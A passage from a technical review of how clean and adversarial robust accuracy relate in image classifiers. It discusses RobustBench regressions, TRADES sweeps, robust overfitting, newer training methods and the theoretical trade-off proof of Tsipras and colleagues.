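|---|---|---|---|
| R above 60% | 9 | +0.76 | 0.90 |
| R above 50% | 16 | +0.74 | 1.34 |
| R above 50%, C below 92% | 13 | +0.39 | 0.97 |
| R above 20% | 19 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
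| All | 21 | −0.45 | −3.86 |

When models come from a single population, dropping those with low robust accuracy usually flattens the line. The remaining models with low clean accuracy have unusually high robust accuracy for their clean accuracy, which raises the low end of the line. For example, raising the cut-off from 50% to 60% reduces the slope from 1.34 to 0.90, although the correlation hardly changes.

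The 50% cut-off has a different effect because it separates two groups of models. No WideResNet-28-10 entry has a robust accuracy between 36.64% and 54.92%, so any cut-off in that gap selects the same 16 models. The five models below the gap have a mean clean accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.1% for the others. Their defences work only partly or not at all, and they lost less clean accuracy. Including them adds points with very low R at the right-hand side of the plot, which lowers the fitted line.

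The positive relation therefore holds among models whose defences are known to work, and we can only know that by attacking them. If all we know about a WideResNet-28-10 is that its clean accuracy is 93%, its robust accuracy could be near 66%, but it could also be zero.

One could instead choose the models by training method before measuring R, but the result may depend on how broad the rule is. A broad rule would include Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation and Bilateral, which are all described as adversarial or interpolation training. Adding these three to the 16 models above the cut-off gives a correlation of −0.14. A narrower rule might exclude them. Selecting models trained with additional images would give exactly the same split as the cut-off, because all 16 models above it used such images and none of the five below it did, but the conclusion would then apply only to models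 trained that way.

WideResNet-34-10, a slightly deeper network with 22 entries in the same table, has no such gap, and the choice of cut-off matters even more. The 15 entries above 50% have a correlation of +0.51 and a slope of 0.86. Lowering the cut-off to 40% adds five models, including the one from Mądry's group, and reduces the correlation to +0.13. Across all 22 entries, the correlation is −0.61. Most of the positive relation among the 15 comes from a single model with 91.47% clean and 62.83% robust accuracy, and without it the correlation is +0.17. RobustBench therefore provides little evidence of a linear relation for this architecture.

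Mixing ordinary and adversarially trained models also weakens the fit under a different threat model. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tested classifiers on images with a small square patch pasted over part of the picture. With random patches, accuracy was close to a linear function of clean accuracy. With patches optimised in advance to cause errors, the correlation fell, and the adversarially trained models lay above the line, losing less of their clean accuracy than the others. The ordinary models probably kept enough accuracy to form a line because the optimised patches were not tailored to each model.

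### The comparison with ordinary models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from four RobustBench tables with ordinary classifiers. One of the tables covers CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In each of the four tables, the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy had a higher mean clean accuracy than the full set.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean C, all | Mean C, ten most robust | Ten most robust minus best ordinary model |
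|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 93.65 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 93.80 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 74.87 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 77.94 | −13.06 |

The averages for all models include the top ten, which makes the differences look smaller. Under the l2 budget, the top ten are half of the set, and the other ten have a mean clean accuracy of 89.78%, about four points below the top ten's mean.

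This comparison uses no 50% cut-off, so it includes the failed defences. It shows that the most robust published models are not the ones that gave up the most clean accuracy. However, comparing two means cannot show whether the relation is linear, or how R changes with C within either group. The comparison also mixes models from different years. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 93.16% for those published in 2023, as data, networks and training improved.

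Two of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget combine a robust network with an ordinary one, and they have the highest clean accuracies in the group, 95.19% and 95.23%. The other eight still average 93.26%. A third model lost about seven points of robust accuracy under a stronger attack and would drop out of the top ten in a ranking by best known robust accuracy. Its replacement would have 92.44% clean accuracy, so the mean for all ten would fall only to 93.52%.

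All forty of these models have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier for their dataset. The best ordinary classifiers often have different architectures and sometimes far more training data, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. Across all the robust models, not just the top ten, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity budget, 3.50 under the l2 budget, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

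About half of these matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published ordinary result for WideResNet-70-16 and used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the four differences are −7.92, −4.04, −13.96 and −8.52. A few robust models beat their matched ordinary network, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the l2 budget and 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 case uses an approximate match.

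Bunzel presents the matched comparison as isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it controls only for architecture. Many robust models had additional images or longer training than the ordinary networks, whose accuracies come from older papers and public code. Both advantages should help the robust models, so the cost of adversarial training with everything else equal may be larger than these figures. (Several figure captions in the paper give accuracy ranges that contradict its tables. One puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less.)

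### Familiar and shifted images

For *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled 706 models, the largest varied collection. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest. For CIFAR-10, they used 20 architectures and trained each one 15 times per threat model. The runs differed in learning rate, batch size and training method, including TRADES with several weights on its robustness term.

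To test whether robustness survives distribution shift, they measured clean and robust accuracy on the usual test images and under 23 shifts, including new test sets, blur, fog and noise. They used a faster substitute for AutoAttack whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. For each shift they fitted four lines, each relating clean or robust accuracy on the usual images to clean or robust accuracy on the shifted images.

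Clean accuracy on familiar images predicted clean accuracy on shifted images, and robust accuracy on familiar images predicted robust accuracy on shifted images, with an r² above 0.9 for most shifts. The fits were weaker for some shifts, such as fog and changes of contrast. When the two accuracies were of different kinds, such as clean accuracy on familiar images and robust accuracy on shifted ones, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet.

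This also limits how strongly clean and robust accuracy can be correlated on the familiar images. If robust accuracy on familiar and shifted images has an r² of 0.9, and clean accuracy has no correlation with shifted robust accuracy, then the correlation must lie between −0.32 and 0.32, because √(1 − 0.9) is about 0.32. The collection has more than twenty times as many models as the WideResNet-28-10 regression, and the relation between clean and robust accuracy is much weaker in it.

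Li and colleagues attribute this to the models they included. A considerable part of the CIFAR-10 collection consists of networks they trained with recipes that produced high clean accuracy but poor robustness. The relation is weak but visible on ImageNet, where most of the models came from public sources. The paper doesn't name the recipes, but TRADES with a low weight on robustness is a likely candidate because that setting favours clean accuracy.

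Li and colleagues removed the worst models by requiring clean and robust accuracy to add up to at least 110 points, which left 557. This filter admits a network with 88% clean and 22% robust accuracy. Feature Scattering and Bilateral, which reversed the relation in the WideResNet-28-10 example, would pass easily. Filtering on the sum also makes the relation less positive, because a model with 75% clean accuracy needs 35% robust accuracy to pass, while one with 88% needs only 22%. It also removes models that are poor on both measures, which would otherwise support a positive relation.

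An r² near zero means only that a line predicts poorly, although the paper treats the poor fits as confirmation that accuracy and robustness usually move in opposite directions. A trade-off within each recipe, combined with differences in quality between recipes, could produce an r² near zero, but so could several other mixtures of effects.

Li and colleagues also use the term "adversarial effective robustness", which is easy to confuse with effective robustness as a residual from clean accuracy. Their baseline predicts robust accuracy under a shift or a new attack from robust accuracy under the familiar attack:

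$$R'(f) = R_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\mathrm{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

The line does not take clean accuracy into account. For example, a method called hypersphere embedding scored 16.2 points above the line under new attacks, so its robustness carried over unusually well to attacks it had not trained on. It had 85.1% clean accuracy and 53.8% robust accuracy on the familiar attack, an unremarkable combination.

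### One training recipe, thousands of architectures

The relation is strongest in a collection where every network was trained with the same recipe. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks. Their networks repeat a small building block with six connections, each of which is one of five operations: two sizes of convolution, an average over neighbouring values, a direct copy, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. They trained each distinct network with seven-step PGD at 8/255, three times on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

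Across the CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack had a Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation applied to ranks) of 0.985. An earlier benchmark by Jung and colleagues provided results for the same architectures after ordinary training.

| Rankings compared, CIFAR-10 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean and PGD accuracy, both after adversarial training | 0.985 |
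| Clean and PGD accuracy, both after ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training, PGD accuracy after adversarial training | 0.970 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training, PGD accuracy after adversarial training | 0.382 |

The third row is the most surprising. An architecture's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its robustness after adversarial training far better than its robustness after ordinary training does. An architecture that learns CIFAR-10 well seems to do so under either kind of training, while the little robustness it has after ordinary training is almost unrelated to how robust it can become with adversarial training.

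This near-perfect ranking is compatible with the lack of a relation in Li and colleagues' collection. A single recipe trains every network toward the same balance of clean and robust accuracy, so the networks differ mainly in how well they learn. When recipes vary, some favour clean accuracy over robustness, which weakens the relation.

The 0.985 is also higher because the architectures vary widely in quality. Some have most of their connections removed and learn very little, so they rank near the bottom on both measures. Wu and colleagues note that the two rankings agree well at the lower end but differ more among the best networks, which are the ones a designer would consider.

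Although the clean and robust rankings disagree at the top, choosing an architecture by clean accuracy loses little robust accuracy within this set. The architecture with the highest average robust accuracy reached 48.2% under PGD at 8/255. A search that tried 150 architectures per run and compared them only by clean accuracy found networks with an average robust accuracy of 47.8%. The same search guided by PGD accuracy reached 48.1%.

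An older search, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), found more variation. It tested 9,360 automatically designed networks, each trained for only ten passes through the data, under a one-step attack. Accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights. But among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned 22 points. The standard deviation was 2.6 points, so most of these networks were close together and a few were far from the rest. A one-step attack is weak, and some of the outliers might not have survived a stronger one. This variation still let the search find architectures that matched a baseline design's clean accuracy and were more accurate under attack.

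## Changing one setting of one model

The architecture search by Wu and colleagues varied the network and kept the training fixed. When researchers instead keep the network fixed and change how they train it, clean and robust accuracy usually move in opposite directions. The first large comparisons used ordinarily trained networks and disagreed about whether the two accuracies rise together or move in opposite directions.

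### Ordinarily trained networks

Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at the usual attack budgets, so these studies compared them by distortion, which is how much an attack must alter an input to change the network's answer. A larger distortion means a more robust network.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, attacked eight ImageNet networks with error rates from 43.2% (a version of AlexNet) down to 25.1% (ResNet-152), using ten training images per class that every network classified correctly. Their attacks computed one direction from the gradient at the original image and moved along it until the label changed. Fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger changes. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel value was 1 step on the 0 to 255 scale for VGG-16, which had 31.6% error, and 9 steps for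 ResNet-152.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main attacks recomputed the gradient at every step and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label. These attacks succeeded on nearly every image, and a search over their settings found the smallest alteration that worked. For l-infinity alterations the fitted law was

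$$D = 0.029\,\ln(1-C) + 0.062$$

where D is the average distortion on the 0 to 1 pixel scale and C is clean accuracy as a fraction. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the error rate takes the same amount off the distortion, 0.029 × ln 2 or about 0.02. The formula gives 9.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for AlexNet, with 56.9% clean accuracy, and 2.8 steps for NASNet, an automatically designed network with 82.7%.

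The law is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network beats it on both measures. Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate one must therefore be less robust, so a line through them slopes downward regardless of the other networks. Some of those other networks do not fit the law. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, has only 59.1% clean accuracy and is also among the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper networks were mostly more accurate and needed slightly larger l-infinity alterations to fool them, so accuracy and robustness rose together.

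The law also fails outside the range of the networks it was fitted to. It gives a distortion of zero at 88.2% clean accuracy and an impossible negative distortion at 88.3%, the clean accuracy of the most accurate model in the 204-model study.

The attacks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. An attack that follows a single direction can need a large change to the image to alter the label, even when a much smaller change in another direction would be enough. Rozsa and colleagues may therefore have measured how misleading each network's first gradient was, as well as its robustness. Their attacks also accepted any wrong label or aimed for the most similar class, while a random target is usually further away. The choice of test images is less likely to explain the later study's trend, because Su and colleagues found the same trend on 327 images that all 18 networks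 classified correctly.

I trust the distortions from the stronger attacks more. They show that NASNet was easier to attack than AlexNet or the VGG networks, but not that ordinary networks in general lose robustness as they become more accurate.

### Distortion or accuracy at a fixed budget

Average distortion and robust accuracy can also rank the same two networks differently. Let D now be the smallest alteration that changes the answer for one correctly classified image. The image survives an attack with budget ε if D is larger than ε, so

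$$R(\epsilon) = C \times P(D > \epsilon), \qquad \text{mean } D = \int_0^\infty P(D > \epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

where P(D > ε) is the stability at that budget. Average distortion adds up stability over all budgets and leaves clean accuracy out.

Suppose network A classifies 60% of clean images correctly, and each of those images needs an alteration of exactly 3 steps. Network B classifies 80% correctly. Half of those images need 1.5 steps and the other half need 4, for an average of 2.75.

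| Attack budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 60% | 80% |
| 2 steps | 60% | 40% |
| 3.5 steps | 0% | 40% |
| 5 steps | 0% | 0% |

Network A is more robust by average distortion, but it has the higher robust accuracy at only one of these four budgets. Both networks have zero robust accuracy at 5 steps, which is why robust accuracy at a large budget cannot rank ordinary networks. Improving clean accuracy without changing the distortions would raise R at every budget where some images survive, but leave average distortion the same. The law fitted by Su and colleagues is therefore not a counterexample to the upward trend on RobustBench, which uses a different measure and differently trained networks.

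### The training budget

The most direct setting to change in adversarial training is the attack budget. Tsipras and colleagues trained a fairly narrow residual network on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. At each one, they compared ordinary training, training only on altered images, and training on batches of half clean and half altered images. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at that row's budget.

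| l-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20 / 0.99 | 90.13 / 69.10 | 89.64 / 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 92.20 / 0.08 | 88.27 / 55.60 | 86.54 / 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 92.20 / 0.00 | 84.72 / 37.56 | 79.57 / 41.93 |

The trade-off appears within each row, where clean accuracy falls from left to right and robust accuracy rises. Clean and robust accuracy fall together down the last column, but only because the test attack becomes stronger from row to row.

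At 8/255, most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from switching from ordinary training to the mixture, which lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 37.6. Replacing the remaining clean images with altered ones lowers clean accuracy by another 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 4.4. At 2/255, the same replacement lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.8. Including clean images therefore does not remove the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues had wanted to check this in case clean accuracy fell only because the model was trained entirely on altered images.

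Results were similar for the l2 budgets. At 320/255 (about 1.25), training on the mixture gave 81.74% clean and 34.45% robust accuracy, while training only on altered images gave 75.75% and 39.76%.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training on altered images with a small l2 budget of 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41% and robust accuracy from 94.67% to 97.70%. At an l2 budget of 2.5, clean accuracy dropped to 97.79%. The effect of this training on clean accuracy therefore depends on both the task and the budget, although Tsipras and colleagues also proved that gaining robustness must lower clean accuracy on one constructed dataset.

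### The penalty weight in TRADES

TRADES gives the designer a direct control over the balance. Zhang and colleagues train the network f to minimise

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean image, which is small when the network gives the right label. The second term penalises only the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. It does not use the label, so the penalty applies whether or not the network classified the clean image correctly. The weight 1/λ sets the strength of this penalty.

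The attack inside the second term searches for the image change that alters the output most. If it started at the clean image, the two outputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero, so it first adds a tiny random change. Standard adversarial training has no such weight to adjust.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below shows the stability.

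| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 29.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 62.0% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 2 to 5 gains only 0.7. A very large weight would lower both accuracies, because the network could avoid the penalty by returning the same output for every image. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight across the whole range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the digits are an easier task.

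The leaderboard shows a similar trade-off between two WideResNet-34-10 models. The one from Mądry's group has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the TRADES model has 84.92% and 53.08%. The TRADES model is therefore 2.2 points lower on clean accuracy and 9.0 points higher on robust accuracy, and its stability is 62.5% compared with 50.5%. The attack on the TRADES model had a slightly smaller budget, 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. That model loses about 4 points of accuracy per 1/255 of budget on average, so the smaller budget accounts for perhaps 0.4 of the 9.0 points.

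The models in that comparison differ in more than the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The leaderboard's TRADES model used a weight of 6. With a weight of 1, the same architecture had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, while the model from Mądry's group had 87.30% and 47.04% in the same table. TRADES was ahead on both, which a change in balance alone would not explain.

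The new loss may not account for all of the improvement. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained networks with standard adversarial training and with TRADES at a weight of 6, using the same schedule for both. With TRADES, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.88 points higher on a ResNet-18 and 0.92 points higher on a WideResNet-28-10, while clean accuracy was 3.25 and 2.14 points lower.

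### Training time

One likely reason for the larger gap on the leaderboard is when training stopped. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, once or twice late in training. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images tends to jump after the learning rate is first lowered, peak soon afterwards and then decline, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Clean accuracy on test images usually keeps improving slightly while robust accuracy on them declines.

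Rice, Wong and Kolter described the pattern in 2020. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) cites their work as showing that overfitting affects test performance more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues also found that stopping standard adversarial training near its peak improved results as much as almost all the improved methods published by then.

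Longer training can therefore look like a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it is a poor one. Suppose that after the peak, clean accuracy rises from 82% to 84% while robust accuracy falls from 52% to 46% (invented figures). Stability then drops from 63.4% to 54.8%. In the TRADES sweep, lowering the weight from 3 to 1 raises clean accuracy by more (3.2 points) and lowers robust accuracy by less (5.0 points). Someone who wants higher clean accuracy would do better to lower the weight than to train past the peak. More training images, including synthetic ones, also reduce the overfitting.

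Wang and colleagues limited the problem in two ways. Their main schedule ran for 110 passes through the data and lowered the learning rate only after passes 100 and 105, which left little time for robust accuracy to decline. They also kept the version of the network from each run that had the highest accuracy under ten steps of PGD. If one method is scored this way and another is scored at the end of a long run, the measured difference between them includes a gain that came from stopping earlier.

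### Slopes within and between groups

The matched results from Wang and colleagues are a real counterpart to the two invented laboratories. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 81.30 / 47.18 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.42 / 51.42 |

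Within the ResNet-18 row, robust accuracy rises by 0.88 points as clean accuracy falls by 3.25, a slope of −0.27. Within the WideResNet row, the slope is −0.43. From the ResNet-18 average to the WideResNet average, robust accuracy rises by 4.24 points and clean accuracy by 5.13, a slope of +0.83. The larger network has higher clean and robust accuracy with every training method.

A line fitted to all four models has a slope of +0.57. For any fitted line of this kind,

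$$b_{\text{all}} = w\, b_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\, b_{\text{between}}$$

where w is the share of the variation in clean accuracy (the sum of squared deviations) that lies within the groups. Here w is 0.22. The within-group slope, pooled over the two networks, is −0.32, so the formula gives 0.22 × (−0.32) + 0.78 × 0.83, which is again 0.57.

The sign of the overall slope therefore depends on how much the models in a collection differ in quality and how much they differ in balance. With these two slopes, the line would be flat at w = 0.72 and slope downward at higher values of w. A difference in w would explain why the relation is so strong in Wu and colleagues' single-recipe collection and not evident in Li and colleagues' mixed one, but neither paper reports the slopes needed to check this.

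### Recent methods that claim to raise both accuracies

Researchers keep proposing training methods that raise clean and robust accuracy together on the same network. These methods can be compared with a sweep of the TRADES weight, which traces a curve of the clean and robust accuracies that TRADES can already reach. A new method improves on TRADES if its robust accuracy is higher at the same clean accuracy. If it only reaches a point on the curve, changing the TRADES weight would have given the same result.

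Papers often summarise the balance by averaging the two accuracies, but the average cannot show this distinction. In the TRADES sweep, changing only the weight, from 0.1 to 3, raises the average from 58.9% to 66.7%.

Redgrave and Czajka keep the training attack away from the parts of the image that matter most for the label. They compute the usual alteration and then set it to zero in those parts. They reason that adversarial training destroys fragile details that are useful for classification, and that protecting the important regions lets the network learn some of them. For CIFAR-10, they find these regions with an adversarially trained network, taking the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half of the total size of its gradient. For a set of bird photographs, they also use outlines drawn by people.

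They trained networks with perturbations of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They report that clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy held steady or improved, with the largest gains against the weakest attacks. They consider these attacks especially important because people in a separate test almost always failed to notice the smallest perturbations.

A weaker training attack would probably also produce gains concentrated at small budgets. In the 204-model study, a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 beat one trained at 8/255 by about 13 points under weak attacks. Protecting half of the gradient also weakens the training attack, while at test time the attacker may alter every pixel. A smaller training budget alone would not explain robust accuracy that holds up at 8/255. The experiments lack a control that uses standard adversarial training at several smaller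 budgets. The closest baseline is friendly adversarial training, which trains on the weakest alterations that still cause an error.

*Robust Alignment* makes two changes. First, its method, RAAT, trains on weaker alterations of images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget (0.8/255) can make it misclassify. The other images keep full-strength alterations. Wang and colleagues based this on a preliminary experiment. When they weakened or removed the alterations of the easily attacked images during training, robust accuracy hardly changed, and with a suitable setting clean accuracy improved. Weakening the alterations of the other images severely reduced robustness.

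The second change is an extra penalty. The program makes two versions of each image by random cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the results. The penalty grows as the network's output on this blend moves away from the same blend of its outputs on the two clean versions. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the network's internal representation follow changes in the image more faithfully.

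The table shows percentage-point differences from standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. MART puts extra weight on misclassified images, Cons-AT penalises the model for giving different outputs on two attacked versions of the same image, and RAAT++ combines RAAT with MART's loss.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
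|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | −3.25 | +0.88 | −2.14 | +0.92 |
| MART | −4.99 | −0.04 | −4.71 | −0.07 |
| Cons-AT | +0.50 | +0.98 | −0.59 | −0.13 |
| RAAT | +0.77 | +1.20 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| RAAT++ | −3.22 | +0.76 | −4.69 | +1.14 |

RAAT is the only method that improves on standard adversarial training in both clean and robust accuracy for both networks, though its clean gain on the WideResNet is negligible. On the ResNet-18, Cons-AT achieves most of the same improvement, and RAAT's lead over Cons-AT of 0.27 and 0.22 points is no larger than the typical spread between runs. For comparison, replacing the ResNet-18 with the WideResNet under standard adversarial training adds 4.57 points of clean accuracy and 4.22 points of robust accuracy.

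A line through the results for standard adversarial training and TRADES approximates the old curve. RAAT lies about 1.4 points above that line for the ResNet-18 and 0.8 points above it for the WideResNet, so it probably moves this part of the curve outward. No similar shift appears at the more robust end, where RAAT++ almost exactly matches TRADES on the ResNet-18. On the WideResNet, RAAT++ has 0.22 points more robust accuracy than TRADES but 2.55 points less clean accuracy, which looks like a move along the curve. Since Wang and colleagues ran TRADES at only one weight, the position of the old curve between and beyond these points is uncertain.

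Their summary of the gains is more favourable than the results for the individual models. For each measure, they compare the better of RAAT and RAAT++ with the best of the four older methods. On the WideResNet, the reported clean gain comes from RAAT and the reported robust gain from RAAT++, so no single network has both.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. The ResNet-18 is 1.8 points more robust with MART than with standard adversarial training under ten steps of PGD, but this advantage disappears under AutoAttack.

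A closer test adds the method to ReBAT, an existing training system that averages the network's weights over the course of training. On a PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 0.79 points and robust accuracy by 0.48. An older method that combines weight averaging with training a network to imitate others has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (84.06%) but lower robust accuracy (49.82%).

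## The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Better training methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy but not removed it. Tsipras and colleagues argued that for some tasks no method can remove it, and proved this for an artificial task. Most researchers who replied accept the proof but dispute whether photographs resemble that task.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

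$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature equals the label with probability p. Each of the others is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean η or −η, depending on the label. Because η is small, one of these features alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

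Suppose p is 0.95, d is 3,600 and η is 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses the sign of a single weak feature is right 52% of the time. The average of all 3,600 weak features has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. This is because its mean is 0.05 or −0.05 and its standard deviation is only 1/60, or about 0.017, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero.

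Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.1, which moves the mean of the average from 0.05 to −0.05. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.1 cannot reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, not just this one. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the l-infinity budget is at least 2η, then

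$$R \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Here δ is the allowed clean error, not a change to an image. With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy.

A counting argument gives the same figure. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct first feature therefore looks just like a clean input with label −1 and an incorrect first feature, and no classifier can label both correctly. Clean inputs with an incorrect first feature make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 1% clean error mislabels at most a fifth of them. It then correctly labels at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that have a correct first feature. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. If the classifier made its errors on other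 clean inputs instead, it would gain less robust accuracy.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. The classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this last limit. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, ordinary training of a common type of linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

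The result depends on four assumptions:

- The reliable feature is sometimes wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures.
- The weak features carry information about the label that the reliable one lacks.
- The attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. With a budget of 0.025 instead of 0.1, the averaging classifier would still be right 93.3% of the time.
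- The correct answer stays the same after the attack, even though the weak features now look exactly like those of the other class.

The amount of training data and the type of classifier play no part. The bound holds even for someone who knows the whole distribution.

To see whether real data behave like this, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results support the mechanism for linear classifiers on an easy task, but they don't show that a better classifier would have the same tradeoff.

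### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes were close enough together relative to the attack budget, some robust errors would be unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes). For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label.

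| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Attack budget (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Attacks on two images can produce the same image only if the originals are within twice the attack budget of each other. On CIFAR-10, twice the budget is 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the closest pair is 54 steps apart. SVHN has the smallest margin, with its closest pair separated by about 1.5 times twice the budget. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

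Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attack budget is at most r. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. An attack of 0.031 can raise the first distance to at most 0.031 and lower the others to no less than 0.181, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The distances are also locally Lipschitz, which means that near the data they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

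The proof requires the distances between all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that very close images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore be possible.

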